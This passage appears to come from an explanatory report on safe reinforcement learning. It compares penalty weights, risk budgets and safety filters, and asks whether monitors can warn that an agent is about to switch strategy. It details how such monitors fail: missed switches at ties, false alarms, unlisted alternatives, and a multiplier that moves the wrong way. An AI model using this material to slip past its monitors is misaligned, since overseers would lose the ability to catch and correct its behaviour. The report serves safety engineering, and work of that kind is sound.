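| Method | Cases with average cost above the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, chosen from the sweep | 7 of 16 | 27% |
| Learned weight, simple update | 4 of 16 | 11% |
| Learned weight, PID update | 7 of 16 | 175% |

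The simple update came closest to respecting the limits, without needing a sweep. But no method was best throughout, and the researchers tested only one set of PID coefficients. They also ask whether designers should train with stricter limits than necessary, because individual runs can break a limit that the average meets.

Fixed penalties suit soft preferences. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they also fit ordinary training software and often work well enough. Fixed weights also avoid the oscillation of learned weights. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this oscillation gets worse when a network learns a separate weight for each state.

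In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem as "bang-bang" behaviour. For a fixed policy, the objective R − λ(C − d) is linear in the penalty weight λ, so the exact solution sets λ to its largest permitted value if the cost C is even slightly above the budget d, and to zero if C is slightly below it. An algorithm that solved for λ exactly at each round would add a switch that the original problem doesn't have. Yu and colleagues propose a nonlinear objective for λ that avoids this.

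A budget also lets the robot change its strategy gradually when the environment changes. Under a penalty weight of 12, the robot abruptly abandons route C at wind strength w = 1.25. Under a budget of 0.20, a robot that knows the wind strength and can randomise goes straight across on 50% of trips at w = 1, 33% at w = 1.2, 27% at w = 1.3 and none at w = 2. Its overall accident rate stays at 0.20.

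### Safety filters

A safety filter replaces any action that could make a failure unavoidable, much like the shield that Feng and colleagues tested. Unlike a penalty or a budget, the filter works whatever the agent is trying to maximise.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) defines the safe set as the largest set of states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure forever. A perfect filter replaces an action only if it might take the agent out of this set, and always substitutes a safe one. The paper proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same perfect filter can do as well, in the limit of training, as the best policy that never fails, because the filter removes only behaviour that such a policy could not use.

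In Safety Gymnasium tasks, agents trained with a safety filter had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered agents. Earlier studies had found that an agent unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and move back and forth as the filter overrides them. Training with the filter lets the agent learn the consequences of its proposals.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail. Routes B and C both carry some risk, so a perfect filter would restrict the delivery robot to A and a reward of 4, even if its designer would accept an accident probability of 0.10. The theorem also requires a non-empty safe set and dynamics that do not change over time. If a storm made every route risky, the safe set would be empty.

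Each approach leaves some abrupt changes in place.

| Approach | Where behaviour can still switch |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | At ties between strategies, when either λ or the environment changes |
| Budget, with randomising | When another strategy overtakes the current mixture, or when no policy can meet the budget |
| Budget, with one strategy per setting | When a strategy's cost crosses the budget, or two permitted strategies tie in reward |
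| Safety filter | When an action enters or leaves the permitted set, or two permitted strategies tie |

A designer can also combine a penalty with a filter. A looser filter that blocked only route C would leave the penalised robot with a single switching point, at λ = 30. Lowering λ below 15 would then no longer triple the accident probability, because the robot would stay on B.

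## Can monitoring give warning of a switch?

Monitoring can give warning if the agent's current strategy loses stability before the agent abandons it. This happens near a fold, where a local optimum disappears. An optimal agent switches when two strategies tie, and its current strategy need not lose stability first, so a monitor for such an agent has to compare that strategy with the alternatives.

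### Critical slowing down

The pothole robot adjusts its position x in small steps to raise −x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx. If random variation in training pushes it a small distance y away from a local optimum, it moves back at a speed of about ky, where the recovery rate k = 3x² − a is the downward curvature at the optimum. With no further pushes, the distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt).

Now suppose random pushes of strength σ keep arriving. In a short time dt they add σ²dt to the variance V of y, while recovery removes 2kV dt. The two balance when

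V = σ²/(2k).

Measurements of y taken a time h apart have a correlation of e^(−kh), which is the lag-1 autocorrelation when h is the interval between successive readings. Near a fold, the peak flattens and k falls toward zero, so disturbances fade more slowly, the variance grows, and successive readings become more strongly correlated. These changes are called critical slowing down.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed the case for using such signals in systems that nobody can model accurately. An observer can also test directly for slowing recovery by giving the system a tiny push and timing its return. Another possible warning is flickering, in which noise moves a system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one.

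### A mixed record

Some of the best evidence that monitoring can give warning comes from lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

The climate record is less consistent. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the distant past. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) cites another that found no slowing before 25 abrupt changes during the last glacial period and attributed them to random fluctuations, though a later study disagreed.

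A monitor can miss a transition because the transition is caused by a sudden shock or because the monitor records the wrong variable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that stable movements in other directions can hide the signal until the system is very close to the fold. Boettiger and colleagues cite a population model in which variance falls before a collapse instead of rising.

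Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Boettiger and colleagues describe a grazing model in which variance and autocorrelation both rise even though the population changes smoothly and never collapses. When switches are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. If one week in 100 precedes a switch, a monitor that catches 90% of switches and raises a false alarm in 10% of other weeks will give about 11 false alarms for every correct alarm.

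Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the signals on ten honey bee colonies, five of which collapsed after mites infested them. They measured how often a collapsing colony had a stronger upward trend in a signal than a surviving one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A decline in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. With only ten colonies, chance alone gives these scores a standard deviation of about 0.19, so they can't show which signal is best.

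Their simulations suggest that lack of data is part of the problem. The model colonies did slow down before collapsing, but a year of measurements gave no lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling rate. In a simulated record of 10,000 days, the signal took about 1,600 days to become significant.

*Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026) reports 247 flights of a drone with either undamaged propellers or 10% or 15% damage to one blade. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage. The autocorrelation of its rotor speeds was higher with 15% damage than with none in 76% of comparisons, and higher with 10% damage in 59%. Wind also raised the autocorrelation, which made moderate damage hard to recognise. The signal needs a baseline from normal flights, and it does not show how far away the threshold is.

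In a related study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) used the signal to predict when drones would lose control. They made drones spin rapidly until they tipped more than 90 degrees. On one drone model, the method gave warning in all 34 flights that ended this way and raised a false alarm in 2 of 11 normal flights. Across the experiments, warnings came up to 0.9 seconds ahead, which may be enough for an automatic controller but not for a human operator. The method does not cover collisions or sudden faults.

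### Why a tie can pass without a signal

The pothole example shows what slowing down would reveal about a change of strategy. The table describes a robot that stays on the left while the advantage b of the right side rises, with a = 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the robot's position, relative to its value at the tie.

| Advantage b | Recovery rate k | Spread | Correlation between readings 0.5 time units apart |
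|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0 (tie) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.53 | 0.65 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.385 (fold) | 0 | No limit | 1 |

An agent that re-optimises moves to the right at b = 0, while the left-hand position is still fully stable. The agent's spread has risen by only 18% since b = −0.3, and nothing in the trend shows that the two positions have become equally good. A nearly level road (a = −0.1) would produce a much stronger signal, with k falling from 1.25 at b = −0.3 to 0.1 at b = 0, even though the best position moves continuously, without a jump.

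Some physical systems also switch at ties. Boettiger and colleagues describe models of dry landscapes where one type of vegetation can replace another. Once rainfall passes a value called the Maxwell point, a local disturbance spreads across the landscape. This can happen far from the fold at any one location, so the landscape as a whole shows no slowing beforehand.

The warning signs to expect from a deployed system depend on how it updates its behaviour. A planner that solves its problem afresh at every step, such as a route finder, can switch as soon as another strategy scores as well as its current one, without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. A policy that keeps learning in small steps may keep its old strategy until the fold, the point where that strategy stops being a local optimum. As it approaches the fold, its behaviour might vary more between updates and take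 more updates to recover from a disturbance.

But noise can make a learning policy switch before it reaches the fold. In the simple network model of *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, the logarithm of the typical waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Ignoring constant factors, halving the batch size would cut a wait of a million steps to about a thousand. Changing the batch size or the learning rate could therefore trigger a switch even if every safety setting stays the same.

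A frozen policy does not re-optimise, but its environment can still change. If the policy takes wind strength as an input, it may change route at a boundary it learned in training, with no slowing down beforehand. If it cannot observe the wind, it keeps its route while the accident rate rises. Slowing down is most relevant when the policy steers a machine that is becoming physically less stable, like the damaged drones.

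### Tests on learning systems

Only a few studies have tested warning signals on learning agents or language models, and they address related problems. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated communities of 25 language-model agents that compete for limited resources, and used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values. In ordinary communities, the stable population was 19.0 agents above the threshold for collapse. This margin was 5.4 agents in communities without benevolence, 11.2 in those without a desire for power, and 21.4 in those without an attachment to tradition. The study also analysed critical slowing down, but it compared separate communities and did not test whether a monitor could warn that a particular one was about to collapse.

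*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) concerns grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises suddenly late in training. In 11 of 13 runs, the commutator defect, a measure of the loss surface, spiked before the rise. But 12 of the 13 runs grokked, so only one could have produced a false alarm.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable* (2026) looks for early warning of a different failure, in which a reinforcement learner's value estimates diverge. This matters for monitoring because an agent with diverging value estimates cannot reliably compare its strategies.

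None of these studies follows a single constrained agent as its penalty weight, risk budget or environment approaches a switching point, so there is no direct evidence that slowing down can warn of such a switch.

### Watching the value gap

For an agent that switches at ties, the most direct quantity to monitor is the value gap, which is the estimated value of the current strategy minus that of the best alternative. When the delivery robot takes the route past the edge (B), the gap is 1 at a penalty weight of λ = 20 and 0.6 at λ = 18. A straight line through these points reaches zero at λ = 15, where the robot switches to going straight across (C). If the environment is changing instead of λ, the gap may follow a curve, so the forecast needs frequent updates.

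The value of a strategy that the agent rarely uses is hard to estimate. A simulator or a learned value function can estimate it, but either may be wrong in conditions the agent has not met. Occasional real trials are more trustworthy, but they are risky and give little data. If the robot tries C on 20 of its next 1,000 trips, it will have about four extra accidents on average, and its estimate of C's accident probability will be roughly 0.30 ± 0.10. At λ = 16, the estimated value is then uncertain by 1.6, eight times the gap of 0.2.

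Comparing many rivals biases the estimate for the best one upward. If ten rivals are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The gap then looks smaller than it is, and the monitor raises false alarms.

The monitor can also miss a competing route that nobody listed. If someone builds a safe footbridge worth 6 when λ = 20, a planner that knows about the bridge will switch immediately, while the monitor still shows a gap of 1. Using the agent's own action values requires no list of routes, but it helps only if those values already reflect the bridge.

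Something similar has worked on language models. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) uses a model's internal vectors to calculate a margin between a good and a bad continuation. The margin's sign predicts whether the output turns bad immediately or only after a run of good output. The prediction was correct in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two near the boundary, where randomness in choosing the next token can decide the outcome. A monitor based on the margin would therefore be least reliable when the models are about to switch.

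### Strategy shares and the multiplier

When an agent randomises, its choices give some information about the alternatives to its usual route. With an entropy bonus of temperature τ = 0.1, someone lowering λ from 17 towards 15 would see the dangerous route become more common before it became the usual one. At τ = 0.01, the dangerous route's share stays below 1% until λ is about 15.2, which leaves little time to react.

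Without randomness, the share jumps from 0 to 100% with no warning. A route log shows the change on the first trip after it happens. An engineer who counted only accidents would need about 50 trips to reliably distinguish a probability of 0.30 from 0.10. To keep a route log, the monitor must recognise each strategy. It should also have a category for trips that fit none of them, because otherwise it may record a new shortcut as a familiar route.

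When the agent has a risk budget, the multiplier measures how much extra reward a little more risk would allow. It is an unreliable warning sign because it can move in the wrong direction. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.20, can randomise, and always finds the best mixture as the wind multiplies every accident probability by w.

| Wind factor w | Straight across (C) | Past the edge (B) | Long way round (A) | Multiplier λ |
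|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 15.0 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1.9 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 7.9 |
| 2.1 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 14.3 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 12.0 |

At w = 2, the robot stops mixing B with C and starts mixing B with A. The multiplier falls to 7.5 as the wind approaches that point, then doubles. Watching for a high multiplier would therefore give no warning of the switch, but watching C's share of the mix would, because it shrinks as the switch approaches.

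The multiplier λ is more useful for detecting a budget that no policy can meet, because an algorithm that learns λ will keep raising it in that case. The warning can be slow, however. If the lowest achievable accident probability is 0.02 and the budget is 0.019, a step size of 1 raises λ by only 0.001 per round. Ordinary oscillation during training could hide this drift for a long time.

### Known switching values

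If tests before deployment have located a switching point, the monitor can track how close the environment is to it. With λ = 12, the robot switches between C and B at a wind factor of w = 1.25. If the wind factor is 1.10 and rising by 0.01 a minute, the switch is 15 minutes away. Perrier recommends this approach for AI systems in general, with critical parameters identified and kept away from their thresholds.

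The method needs an accurate sensor and a switching value that still applies. A value measured with wind on every route no longer holds when wind affects only one, because the point at which the routes tie moves. Retraining the agent can also move that point. A sudden gust may exceed the switching value before anyone can respond.

### Changing settings in stages

An engineer who wants to lower λ from 20 to 14 can do it in steps of 0.5, checking the value gap and the route log after each one. With smaller steps, the engineer can tell which one caused a switch and has fewer further changes to undo, but the accident probability still triples at the λ = 15 switch. A learning agent may not return to its old strategy when λ returns to its old value, so the engineer should save the previous policy and restore it along with the old setting.

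Trying the new setting on a small share of trips limits the harm. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day on B, and a proposed setting would unexpectedly move it to C. Applying the setting to 5% of trips for a day would cause about 10 extra accidents, and those 50 trips would be enough to detect the higher accident rate. Applying it to the whole fleet would cause about 200 extra accidents.

A trial on a calm day can miss a switch that happens only in strong wind. A trial on only a few agents can also miss a switch when agents affect one another. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated communities, the population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence. A trial that changed only 5% of the agents might therefore have looked harmless.

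### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode

If the wind hovers around w = 1.25, a robot with λ = 12 may keep alternating between routes. An engineer can prevent this by having the robot move to B when w rises above 1.25 and return to C only when w falls below 1.05. Thermostats use the same kind of rule. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the usual fluctuations in the wind readings.

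This rule adds hysteresis by design, which delays the robot's return to C. If the wind drops steadily by 0.01 a minute, the robot returns 20 minutes later than an optimal agent would. During the delay, it loses at most 0.48 of penalised value per trip, while its accident probability is a third of what it would be on C.

The engineer should place the gap so that the robot enters the safer mode promptly and waits before leaving it. With thresholds of 1.45 for entering B and 1.25 for leaving it, the robot would instead delay its switch to B while the wind was rising, and would keep going straight across until its accident probability reached 0.435.
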